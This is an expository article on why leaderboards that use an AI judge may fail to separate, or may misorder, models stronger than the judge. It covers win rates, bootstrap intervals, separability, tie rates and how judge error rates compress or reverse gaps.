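# Ceiling Effects in Leaderboards Where an AI Judge Ranks Models Stronger Than Itself

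## How an AI-judged leaderboard works and what a ceiling would look like

An AI-judged leaderboard is a public ranking of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in which another language model acts as the judge. The organisers send the same prompts to every model being ranked, called a contestant, and the judge decides which answers are better.

These leaderboards became common in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was stronger than nearly every model it judged, but by late 2024 this was no longer true. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a copy of one leaderboard's results, lists OpenAI's o1-mini first, o1-preview second and GPT-4 Turbo seventh under a GPT-4 judge. Once models are as strong as the judge, it may be unable to tell the best ones apart, or may rank them in the wrong order.

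### From one prompt to a ranking

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure behind Arena-Hard, a leaderboard from UC Berkeley. One sample prompt asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, which writes music with letters. The model being ranked and a fixed model called the anchor each write a tune. Every ranked model competes against the anchor's answers, and on Arena-Hard the anchor is an early version of GPT-4.

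The judge, by default GPT-4 Turbo, receives the prompt and the two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. It must first write its own answer, then look for mistakes in the other two and weigh how helpful, relevant and concise they are. It ends with one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". For the folk tune, the judge composed a melody in D major and noted that GPT-4's tune had a traditional two-part form while GPT-3.5 Turbo's was a simple repeated phrase. It found GPT-4's answer slightly better, which counts as a narrow loss for GPT-3.5 Turbo as the contestant.

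The judge then compares the same pair in the opposite order, because the order alone can change the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with pairs of very similar answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and an early Claude model did so in 24%. Arena-Hard counts both verdicts. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule in their own experiments, where an answer had to win in both orders and any other result counted as a tie.

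With 500 prompts and two orders, each contestant collects 1,000 verdicts, and a heavy defeat costs more than a narrow one. The verdicts become a win rate, roughly the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the contestant's answer to the anchor's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, give a compact formula for another leaderboard, AlpacaEval:

win rate = 100 × the average, over all prompts, of f

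Here f is the judge's probability that the contestant's answer is better. The anchor scores exactly 50% against itself. The leaderboard ranks contestants by win rate.

Arena-Hard puts one more step in between, the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning paired contests into ratings. It gives each contestant i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

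A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Since every comparison on Arena-Hard involves the same anchor, these strengths carry much the same information as the win rates, and the organisers convert them back into win rates for publication. Estimating strengths is more useful on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, because each model there meets many different opponents. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind that site, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1124 and OpenAI's o3 a rating of 1079, based on votes released in July 2025. On the conventional Elo scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, this 45-point gap means that the higher-rated model wins about 56% of the time.

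### Scoring answers one at a time

A judge can also mark each answer from 1 to 10 without an anchor, which takes only one reading per answer. Zheng and colleagues noted that the judge may then miss subtle differences between two answers it never sees side by side, and that absolute marks are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. The scale also stops at 10. In their 2023 results, GPT-4 averaged 8.99 with GPT-4 as the judge, so any better model could score at most about one point higher.

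*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compares the two methods by reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as more of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the systems. The paper finds that when one judge marks answers singly, no number of prompts raises reliability to 0.80. When the judge compares pairs in both orders, the upper limit rises to 0.986. In comparisons, though, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, a bias larger than the typical lead that published work reports for one model over another.

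### Four leaderboards

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up question. GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average of its 160 marks. The published scores do not use an anchor model.

AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions, many of them simple. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the anchor, and the two answers appear in random order. Because judges tend to favour long answers, a later correction estimates what the win rate would be if the contestant's answers were as long as the anchor's.

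Arena-Hard draws its 500 prompts from about 200,000 that users typed into Chatbot Arena. A language model rated the prompts on seven qualities, such as complexity and the need for technical accuracy, and the organisers kept only those with high ratings. The benchmark scores each model by comparing its answers with those of the GPT-4 anchor.

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) takes 1,024 tasks from real conversations between users and chatbots. It excludes tasks that several strong models all rated as easy, and gives the judge a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. The judge scores each response from 1 to 10 and also compares it with responses from three baseline models of very different strength: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. In these comparisons, a clear win earns +1, a slight win +0.5, a tie 0, a slight loss −0.5 and a clear loss −1.

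Developers use such boards partly because human judging is slow and expensive. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, 1,000 human judgements cost $300 and took about ten hours, while 1,000 from GPT-4 cost under $14 and took about 24 minutes. A full AlpacaEval run now costs less than $10, an Arena-Hard run about $20, and WildBench's single-answer marking about $5. Cheap marking lets a team test many versions of a model during development, a benefit that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lists. Many chatbot requests also have no answer key. For example, one MT-Bench task is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, which no program can mark right or wrong.

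AlpacaEval's documentation warns against using the scores for important decisions such as whether to release a model. Developers nevertheless justify many releases of leading models partly by scores from AI judges, according to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026).

### Reading the numbers

Every score rests on a limited set of prompts, and a different set would have produced a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval estimates how much the score would vary. Arena-Hard's organisers compute it by bootstrapping. They resample the existing verdicts, repeating some and omitting others, and recalculate the win rates. After 100 rounds, they take the middle 95% of the results. In one of their tables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads with 79.3% (95% interval 77.2 to 81.3), and Athene-70B is fifth with 77.6% (74.9 to 79.8). The intervals overlap, so there is little reason to call either model better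 based on this table.

Bootstrapping measures only sampling error. If a judge misreads every long proof in the same way, the mistake recurs in every resample and doesn't widen the confidence interval.

Researchers mostly use correlations to compare two whole rankings. Spearman's correlation is based on how far each model's position differs between the two rankings. Kendall's is the share of model pairs that the rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Both equal 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

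Neither Spearman's nor Kendall's correlation is a good measure of agreement at the top of a list. If two rankings of twenty models differ only in that the best five are in reverse order, Spearman's correlation is still 0.97 and Kendall's 0.89. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the post that launched Arena-Hard, criticises Spearman's measure on similar grounds and adds that it ignores the uncertainty in each position. Lin and colleagues partly addressed the problem by calculating a separate correlation for the six best models, using Pearson's version, which compares scores instead of positions. With only six models, however, a single one can change the result considerably.

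### What counts as a ceiling

A ceiling effect occurs when a test cannot measure the differences among the best contestants. The standard example is an exam so easy that a good student and a brilliant one both get full marks.

A related term, saturation, describes the symptom without specifying its cause. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines 60 widely used tests and calls a test saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the leading models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that draws on that study, counts 29 of the 60 as having high or very high saturation. One familiar example is HumanEval, a set of programming problems graded automatically by running the code, which shows that leading models can bunch together even without an AI judge.

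On an AI-judged leaderboard, the ceiling may also sit well below the top of the scale. Suppose a judge recognises improvements in an answer only up to a certain quality. It can't distinguish between models beyond that point, so they might all settle at a win rate of 80% against the anchor. The best model's lead would then disappear from the table even though no win rate was near 100%.

A ranking inversion is a different fault, in which the leaderboard separates two models but puts them in the opposite order from a better measurement. Bunching makes inversions more likely because a small error can swap two neighbours, but a strongly biased judge can also invert two models that are far apart.

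### What "stronger than the judge" can mean

In the simplest sense, a model is stronger than the judge if it ranks higher on the same leaderboard, as o1-mini does when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge. This is weak evidence, because the ranking comes from the judge whose competence is in doubt. Higher accuracy on the tasks is a firmer criterion, but it requires tasks with known answers.

The third sense, in which the contestant gives answers that the judge cannot check, matters most for a ceiling. Checking and solving are separate abilities, and a model can fail at either while succeeding at the other. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly calculated a bookshop total of $280 when asked directly. When judging two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it added up the prices incorrectly and declared $295 correct. Conversely, a judge unable to solve 4x³ − 9x − 14 = 0, an equation from an MT-Bench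 question, could still confirm the answer x = 2 by substituting it: 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. A model weaker than a contestant at a task may therefore still judge the contestant's answers accurately, at least where they are easy to check.

### Five reasons why the top might bunch

Easy prompts are one possible cause of a ceiling. AlpacaEval includes the question "What is the capital of Australia?", and two competent models will both reply Canberra. Li and colleagues rated prompts on seven quality criteria and compared pairs of models on them. The stronger model's win rate rose as the prompts became higher in quality and more demanding.

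A leaderboard may also have too few prompts to confirm small leads. The standard error of a win rate p over n prompts, a measure of its chance variation, is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a win rate of 70%, this is 1.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and would be about 5 points with 80. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

A ceiling can also come from an anchor far weaker than the contestants. AlpacaEval's first version used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as its anchor, and GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time. Any model better than GPT-4 could score at most 4.7 points higher.

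Judge error is the cause most closely tied to the judge's own ability. A judge that misses the flaw separating two good answers will call a tie or choose on irrelevant grounds such as length. Some of the error is inconsistency. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reports that the same judge, given the same inputs and with its randomness set to zero, reverses enough close verdicts between runs to matter. The judge's habits also affect the ranking, so replacing the judge can change it, as *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) points out.

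Finally, the models may really be equal, in which case bunching is the correct result. According to the launch post for Arena-Hard, a good benchmark should be uncertain about models that are truly similar. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, differences between ten current leading models accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2% of the variation in results on three of four sets of prompts. These figures alone cannot show whether the models were nearly equal or the measurement was too coarse.

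Separating these causes requires changing one part of the procedure at a time. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) varied the judge by having several models score the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores from two Qwen judges clustered near 10, especially those from the larger model, while two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores across the scale. Because the solutions were the same, the clustering came from the judges.

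*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) changed the texts being judged instead. Its judges had given tightly bunched marks to reference translations and summaries, which serve as examples of good answers. When a subset of the same judges marked the output of real systems, each judge's marks were lower on average and more spread out. These judges could tell good work from bad, but the reference texts had differed little in quality.

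## Measuring whether a leaderboard can tell models apart

To show that a leaderboard has a ceiling, one has to show that it fails to separate its best models, which requires a measure of how well it separates any two. A gap between two win rates means little unless we know how uncertain both are. In their paper on Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues proposed three measures of separation, all based on bootstrap confidence intervals.

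### The three Arena-Hard measures

With 100 rounds of resampling, only two or three rounds fall beyond each end of a 95% interval, so repeating the resampling would move the ends a little.

Separability with confidence is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap:

separability = pairs with non-overlapping intervals / all pairs

Twenty models form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The measure uses no outside ranking, so it cannot show whether the order is right.

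Agreement with confidence adds a reference ranking, in this case the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Each pair of models scores:

- +1 if both rankings separate the two models and put them in the same order
- −1 if both rankings separate them but in opposite orders
- 0 if either ranking fails to separate them

The measure is the average of these scores. A benchmark that never separates any pair gets 0.

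The pair rank Brier score adapts a method from 1950 for grading probability forecasts. The bootstrap gives each model i an average score μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². If the scores are roughly normal and independent, the benchmark's forecast that model i is worse than model j is

Pᵢⱼ = Φ((μⱼ − μᵢ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The outcome Oᵢⱼ is 1 if the human ranking places i below j and 0 if it does not. Over N pairs,

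Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (Pᵢⱼ − Oᵢⱼ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a benchmark that always answered 50% would score 0.25. Suppose one benchmark gives a 60% chance that a certain model is the better of two, and another gives 90%. They score 0.16 and 0.01 if that model is better, and 0.36 and 0.81 if it is worse, so the score penalizes the more confident mistake much more heavily.

All three measures are less reliable if the intervals are too narrow. The two verdicts on each Arena-Hard prompt are related, so resampling them as if they were independent would overstate the evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a similar effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. The anchor's score is fixed, so its interval has no width, which makes the anchor slightly easier to separate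 from other models.

### The comparison of April 2024

Li and colleagues applied the measures to twenty models that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena in April 2024 and also appeared on AlpacaEval. They used the human ranking as the reference.

| Measure | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% | 85.8% |
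| Agreement with confidence | 26.6% | 82.5% | 90.9% | – |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.899 | 0.919 | 0.932 | – |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.642 | 0.779 | 0.800 | – |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.069 | – |

The agreement figures are consistent only with the rule in the earlier launch post by Li and colleagues, which averages over the model pairs that human votes can separate. The paper describes an average over all pairs, but under that definition no benchmark could exceed 85.8%, and Arena-Hard reached 90.9%.

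MT-Bench's agreement was low because it separated only about 43 of the 190 pairs, while human votes separated about 163. Even if it had put all 43 in the right order, its agreement would have been only about 26%, which is roughly what it scored. So it confidently put very few pairs, if any, in the wrong order. This also explains why its Brier score is better than AlpacaEval's, although AlpacaEval separated nearly four times as many pairs.

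A leaderboard can also have the opposite fault, separating models with high confidence but ranking many of them wrongly. This happened when Li and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's judge with Llama 3 70B. Separability stayed high at 81.6%, but agreement fell to 65.6% and the Brier score worsened to 0.196. Those figures imply that the Llama judge reversed at least ten pairs with high confidence.

These results are dated, and they provide little evidence about models stronger than the judge. The strongest of the twenty models was a version of GPT-4 Turbo released a few months after the version that did the judging. The others included much weaker models, such as Vicuna-33B and Llama 2 70B.

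### Why a high correlation can hide a blurred top

MT-Bench's Spearman correlation of 0.899 looks close to Arena-Hard's 0.932, even though MT-Bench separated only about a quarter as many model pairs. Because Spearman's measure ignores uncertainty, a lead of 0.01 points can count as much as a lead of 3.

Getting the broad order right is also enough for a high correlation. A benchmark that correctly sorts twenty models into a top seven, a middle seven and a bottom six, but orders each group at random, would have an average Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking. That is about the same as MT-Bench's, although the benchmark could not tell any two of the top seven models apart. With four groups of five, the average would rise to 0.94. MT-Bench may have ordered models within such groups better than chance, but we can't tell from its correlation alone.

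### How weak models raise separability

Separability has a similar weakness, because it counts every pair equally. Take four invented models whose intervals all extend two points either side of the win rate:

| Model | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 78.0 to 82.0 |
| B | 77.5% | 75.5 to 79.5 |
| C | 75.0% | 73.0 to 77.0 |
| D | 30.0% | 28.0 to 32.0 |

The intervals of A and B overlap, as do those of B and C. The intervals of the other four pairs (A–C, A–D, B–D and C–D) do not, so separability is 4/6, or 67%. Among the top three models, only A and C have intervals that do not overlap, so separability is 1/3, or 33%.

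Suppose two weaker models join the leaderboard, with win rates of 20% and 10% and intervals of the same width. Neither interval overlaps any other model's, so 13 of the 15 pairs are now distinct and separability rises to 87%. That is about Arena-Hard's figure for 2024, but the top three models are no easier to tell apart than before.

The effect grows with the size of the table. In a list of twenty models where the best five all overlap and every other pair separates, separability would be 180/190, or about 95%. In the Arena-Hard table led by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of the ten pairs among the top five separates.

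Separability figures are comparable only when they cover the same models, as they did in the 2024 comparison. Detecting a ceiling requires the figure for the top models alone.

### Overlapping intervals and paired tests

Checking whether intervals overlap is easy because it needs only the published table, but it misses real differences. In the invented example, two intervals that each extend two points either way stop overlapping only when the models are more than four points apart. That standard is too strict, because such a gap would arise by chance only if both scores had unlucky errors in opposite directions.

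A better test looks at the uncertainty of the difference itself. Miller gives two versions, where SE is a model's standard error and r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompts:

unpaired SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

paired SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. For models A and B, the unpaired test requires a gap of 2.8 points. If r is 0.5, the paired test requires only 2.0, so A's 2.5-point lead over B is significant, and so is B's lead over C. This raises the separability of the top three models from 33% to 100% without any new verdicts.

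Pairing scores by prompt works because models tend to do badly on the same prompts. When two students sit the same exam, its difficulty affects both, so it cannot explain the gap between their marks as it could if they had sat different exams. On an anchored leaderboard, a prompt that the anchor answered unusually well lowers both models' scores in the same way.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half the problems, the smallest difference an unpaired test can confirm is about 11 percentage points. A paired test lowers this to 8, and averaging several answers per problem lowers it further, to between 2 and 4. A program marks HumanEval answers, so the gain may differ on a leaderboard that uses an AI judge.

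Wang also explains why reporting a single interval per model can mislead on any leaderboard with a fixed anchor. Two models may answer much like each other but very differently from the anchor. Their results against the anchor then vary widely from prompt to prompt, so both get wide intervals, but the difference between their results hardly varies. The intervals would overlap even if one model were consistently a little better.

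For this reason, *Pinned and Still Unstable* uses a paired bootstrap. Each round draws one set of prompts for both models and checks whether the higher-ranked model is still ahead. The paper treats two models as indistinguishable if the order holds in fewer than 95% of 20,000 rounds. Even under this more sensitive test, six of nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard were indistinguishable when scored by the paper's main judge.

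If twenty models were equally good, testing all 190 pairs at the 5% level would still produce nine or ten false positives on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach by analysing several models together. With only two models, its test amounts to checking whether the 95% interval for their difference excludes zero.

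Like the bootstrap, a paired test leaves any bias in the judge untouched. It may only confirm a biased lead with greater confidence.

### The indistinguishable top group

A more direct measure of the top of a leaderboard is the number of models it cannot separate from the leader, counting the leader itself. In the invented example, this group contains A and B under the overlap rule. C overlaps with B but not with A, so it is outside the group.

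Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, calculated the size of this group for 39 models on a German benchmark for public administration, which combines AI judges with other automatic measures. The top group contained only the leader on summarisation, seven models on topic extraction, sixteen on question answering and ten on the combined score.

The same 39 models took all three tests, so the size of the group depends on the test as well as on the models. Summarisation had the narrowest intervals, with a typical width of 4.6% of the distance between the best and worst scores, compared with 12.9% for question answering. Dalerci and colleagues interpret the sixteen models as comparable in quality, but a test with wider intervals would also produce a large group even if the models differed in quality. They used the overlap rule, so a paired test might have produced smaller groups.

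### What a tie can mean

The measures so far concern whole models, but the tie rate concerns individual comparisons. It is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers neither answer. It also depends on the scoring rule, because some evaluations count a pair as tied if the judge changes its verdict when the order of the answers is reversed.

Ties usually count as half a win, which pulls win rates towards 50%. If t is the tie rate and q is the share of the remaining comparisons that a contestant wins, then

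win rate − 50% = (1 − t) × (q − 50%)

If a tie counts as half a win, a model that wins 60% of its decided comparisons has a win rate of 59% when one comparison in ten is a tie, but 54% when six in ten are.

Human votes suggest that a draw is often evidence that the prompt was too easy to tell two models apart, not that the models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three collections of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30 to 40% of comparisons were draws. GPT-4.1 scored the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer among the most unequal pairs. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 1 to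 3% in relative terms.

Two answers can also tie because both are poor. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of votes in its data were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". If a leaderboard merges these two categories, readers can't tell prompts that every model can handle from prompts that none can.

An AI judge may also miss a real difference between two answers. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested this with pairs of passages from search results whose relevance was already known. One passage in each pair was more relevant, so every tie was a mistake. The judges called a tie in about 24% to over 45% of comparisons, and more often when the two passages were closer in relevance. They rarely preferred the less relevant passage.

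Different judges can also have very different tie rates on the same answers. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on English-to-Chinese and English-to-Russian translations from up to 18 systems, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Tie rate, Chinese | Tie rate, Russian |
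|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13–14% | 11–12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17–18% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32–54% | 31–44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59–62% | 53–54% |

The ranges cover two settings, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Every judge compared the same translations, so translation quality cannot explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash tied more than four times as often as its successor. Most ties were contradictions, in which the judge changed its verdict when the order of the translations changed, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 almost all were.

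The method of judging also affects how often answers tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scored answers one at a time using only about twenty different values, and two answers to the same prompt received identical scores 67% of the time. Many of these ties came from the coarse scale. When a capable judge compared the answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and its choices recovered some of the information the scores had hidden.

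A judge can avoid ties by guessing, so a low tie rate doesn't prove that it is a good judge. Wu and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with human ratings of the translations. On individual Chinese pairs, the Kendall correlation with these ratings was 0.23 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with both using written reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash's extra decisions were therefore better than guesses.

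The difference narrowed when Wu and colleagues added up each translation's wins and losses against the seven others, which gave Spearman correlations with the human ratings of 0.31 and 0.26. Gemini 2.5 Flash even picked the best Chinese translation slightly more often, in 21% of cases against 18%. Adding up many comparisons can recover much of the ranking from a judge that often declares ties, if its other verdicts tend to favour the better answer.

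## Why judge errors shrink differences and when they reverse them

Many unreliable verdicts can still produce a correct ranking, but random errors shrink the measured difference between two models. If the judge makes more errors on one model than the other, their order can reverse.

### How random errors shrink a lead

Suppose model A gives the better answer on a share p of prompts and model B on the rest. The judge picks the better answer with probability q, whichever model wrote it. A then wins a prompt either because its answer is better and the judge recognises this, or because its answer is worse and the judge makes a mistake:

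A's observed share = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + (2q − 1)(p − 1/2)

If the judge is right with probability q, its errors multiply model A's lead over an even split by 2q − 1. For example, if A is better on 60% of prompts, a judge that is right 90% of the time gives A 58% of the wins, and one that is right 60% of the time gives A 52%.

The factor 2q − 1 is the share of prompts on which the judge can tell which answer is better, assuming it guesses at random on the rest. A judge that can tell on 80% of prompts also guesses correctly on half of the remaining 20%, so it is right 90% of the time and its factor is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

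A smaller lead takes more prompts to confirm. A 95% interval around 58% excludes 50% with about 150 prompts, but an interval around 52% needs about 2,400. With a perfect judge, about 90 would be enough. These numbers give only an even chance of confirming the lead, because the measured share will vary around 58% or 52%. An 80% chance takes about twice as many prompts.

If B is the anchor and there is one independent verdict per prompt, Arena-Hard's 500 prompts are enough to confirm a true 60% share only if the judge is right at least 72% of the time. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, that minimum is about 67%.

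Declaring a tie is better than guessing because, if ties count as half a win, the expected result is the same but varies less by chance. The judge that reported 52% can tell which answer is better on only 20% of prompts. If it declared a tie on the rest, about 480 prompts would be enough instead of 2,400. Forcing a judge to choose therefore helps only if its extra choices are better than guesses.

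### Marking answers right or wrong

The same thing happens when a judge marks single answers as correct or incorrect. Two rates describe its errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. For a contestant with true accuracy a,

observed accuracy = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this approach to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who estimated how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives what it means for comparing models. If the judge has the same two rates for both contestants, then

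observed gap = J × true gap, where J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. In Fiedler's tests on multiple-choice questions, J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. A true gap of 5 points appears as about 3.4 points when J is 0.67 and less than half a point when J is 0.09. Scaling the scores back up doesn't make the models easier to tell apart, because it widens the confidence intervals too.

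A generous judge can separate contestants as well as a strict one. Take two contestants that are 90% and 85% accurate. A judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones gives them 88.0% and 84.5%. A stricter judge that accepts 75% and 5% gives them 68.0% and 64.5%. J is 0.70 for both judges, so both shrink the 5-point gap to 3.5 points. High scores alone are therefore poor evidence of a ceiling. However, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the judge accepts every answer. Every contestant then scores 100%, whatever its true accuracy.

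### Why the gaps at the top can shrink most

If J were the same for all prompts and answers, it would narrow every gap in the table by the same proportion. The top scores bunch more than the rest only if the judge is worse on the prompts that separate the best models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* notes that a judge's reliability is rarely uniform, and therefore allows separate error rates for different groups of prompts and answers.

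In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how a judge's reliability changes with problem difficulty. Fifteen models, from small open models to GPT-4o, solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 without seeing the answer key. The judges accepted correct solutions less often as the problems became harder, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend.

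Better judges helped little on the hard problems, which the 15 models solved 10 to 30% of the time on average. In mathematics, the average of the judges' success rates on correct and incorrect solutions levelled off at about 65%, or a J of 0.30. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own problem-solving ability.

Suppose a test has 80 routine problems, where J is 0.90, and 20 hard ones, where J is 0.30. Two middling models solve 60 and 70 of the routine problems and none of the hard ones. They are ten points apart, and the judge's scores put them nine points apart. Two leading models solve all the routine problems, plus 5 and 15 of the hard ones. They are also ten points apart, but the judge's scores put them only three points apart. If J were zero on the hard problems, the two leaders would tie no matter how many prompts the test had.

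J can be negative. Zhou and colleagues found that the judges did worse than guessing on hard reasoning problems in ordinary language. A judge that is wrong more often than right reverses the true order on those problems, even if it treats every model alike.

### How unequal errors reverse the order

Suppose contestant A is truly 90% accurate and B is 85% accurate. The judge accepts 5% of wrong answers from either model. It accepts 98% of B's correct answers but only 90% of A's:

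- A's observed accuracy is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 81.5%
- B's observed accuracy is 0.98 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = about 84.1%

The better model now trails by about 2.5 points. Fiedler observed this kind of reversal on biology questions, although both judges were newer or larger than the contestants.

The closer two models are in quality, the smaller the difference in how the judge treats them needs to be to reverse their ranking. In the table, A stays at 90% and the judge treats B as described above.

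| B's true accuracy | The order reverses if the judge accepts less than this share of A's correct answers |
|---|---|
| 70% | 77.3% |
| 85% | 92.8% |
| 89% | 97.0% |

To reverse the order, the judge has to accept A's correct answers about 21 points less often than B's when the true gap is 20 points, but only one point less often when the gap is one point.

For accurate models, rejected correct answers affect the score more than accepted wrong ones. If a model is right 90% of the time, a one-point drop in the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers lowers its score by 0.9 points, while a one-point rise in the rate for wrong answers raises it by only 0.1. On a very hard test, wrong answers that persuade the judge matter more. Suppose A solves 25% of the problems and B solves 20%, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both. If it also accepts 10% of A's wrong answers and 20%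 of B's, B outscores A, 34% to 30%.

### What more prompts can and cannot fix

The next table gives the chance that a test puts the better model, A, ahead. In the middle column, A is better on 60% of prompts and the judge picks the better answer 60% of the time. The right-hand column uses the example in which A is 90% accurate and B is 85% accurate, and assumes their results are independent.

| Prompts | Equal errors | Unequal errors |
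|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 32% |
| 500 | 81% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

More prompts make the correct order more likely when the errors are equal, because the expected result still favours A. With unequal errors, the expected result favours B, so B's false lead becomes more likely as prompts are added and would typically pass an ordinary significance test after about 1,700.

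Correcting the order requires evidence about the judge's errors on each model, such as answers that people have labelled, or a different judge.

### When a judge rejects correct answers

Zhou and colleagues found one reason why a judge may reject a strong contestant's correct answers. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the contestant's solution with their own. On hard problems, the judges' own solutions were wrong more often, so correct answers failed to match them. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to check the judges' written reasoning and found such a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Arena-Hard's judge also writes its own answer first, so it could make the same kind of error.

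A judge is more likely to reject a correct answer when it cannot solve the problem itself. This affects a model stronger than the judge more, because some of its correct answers are to such problems. The error alone shrinks the stronger model's lead but doesn't reverse it. If model A solves every problem model B solves and a few harder ones, each extra correct answer still adds to A's expected lead, as long as the judge accepts correct answers to those harder problems more often than wrong ones.

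The order can reverse when the two models are good at different things. Suppose A solves eight more hard problems than B, and B solves five more routine ones, so A is three ahead overall. If J is 0.45 on the hard problems and 0.93 on the routine ones, A gains 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 in judged score and B gains 0.93 × 5 = 4.65. The judge therefore ranks B ahead by about one problem, even though it treats the two models identically on any given problem.

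A judge might also treat two correct answers to the same problem differently. For example, it may accept a standard proof but reject a valid one that uses a method it doesn't recognise. If the stronger contestant uses such methods more often, the judge will accept a smaller share of its correct answers than of the weaker contestant's.

But Zhou and colleagues also found errors that favoured the stronger models, and such errors can exaggerate a strong model's lead. Judges were slightly more likely to accept a correct answer if it came from a stronger model, and much more likely to accept a wrong one. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the small model Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

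To compare the contestants fairly, Zhou and colleagues based their finding about correct answers only on problems that every contestant had solved at least once in 64 attempts. This excludes problems that only the strongest models can solve, where a judge's own solution is most likely to be wrong. The results therefore don't show whether judges reject the best models' correct answers more often on those problems.

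### When scores are enough to recover the true ranking

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, asked what conditions a judge must meet for its scores alone to reveal the correct ranking of the models. They assumed an unlimited number of prompts to exclude sampling error.

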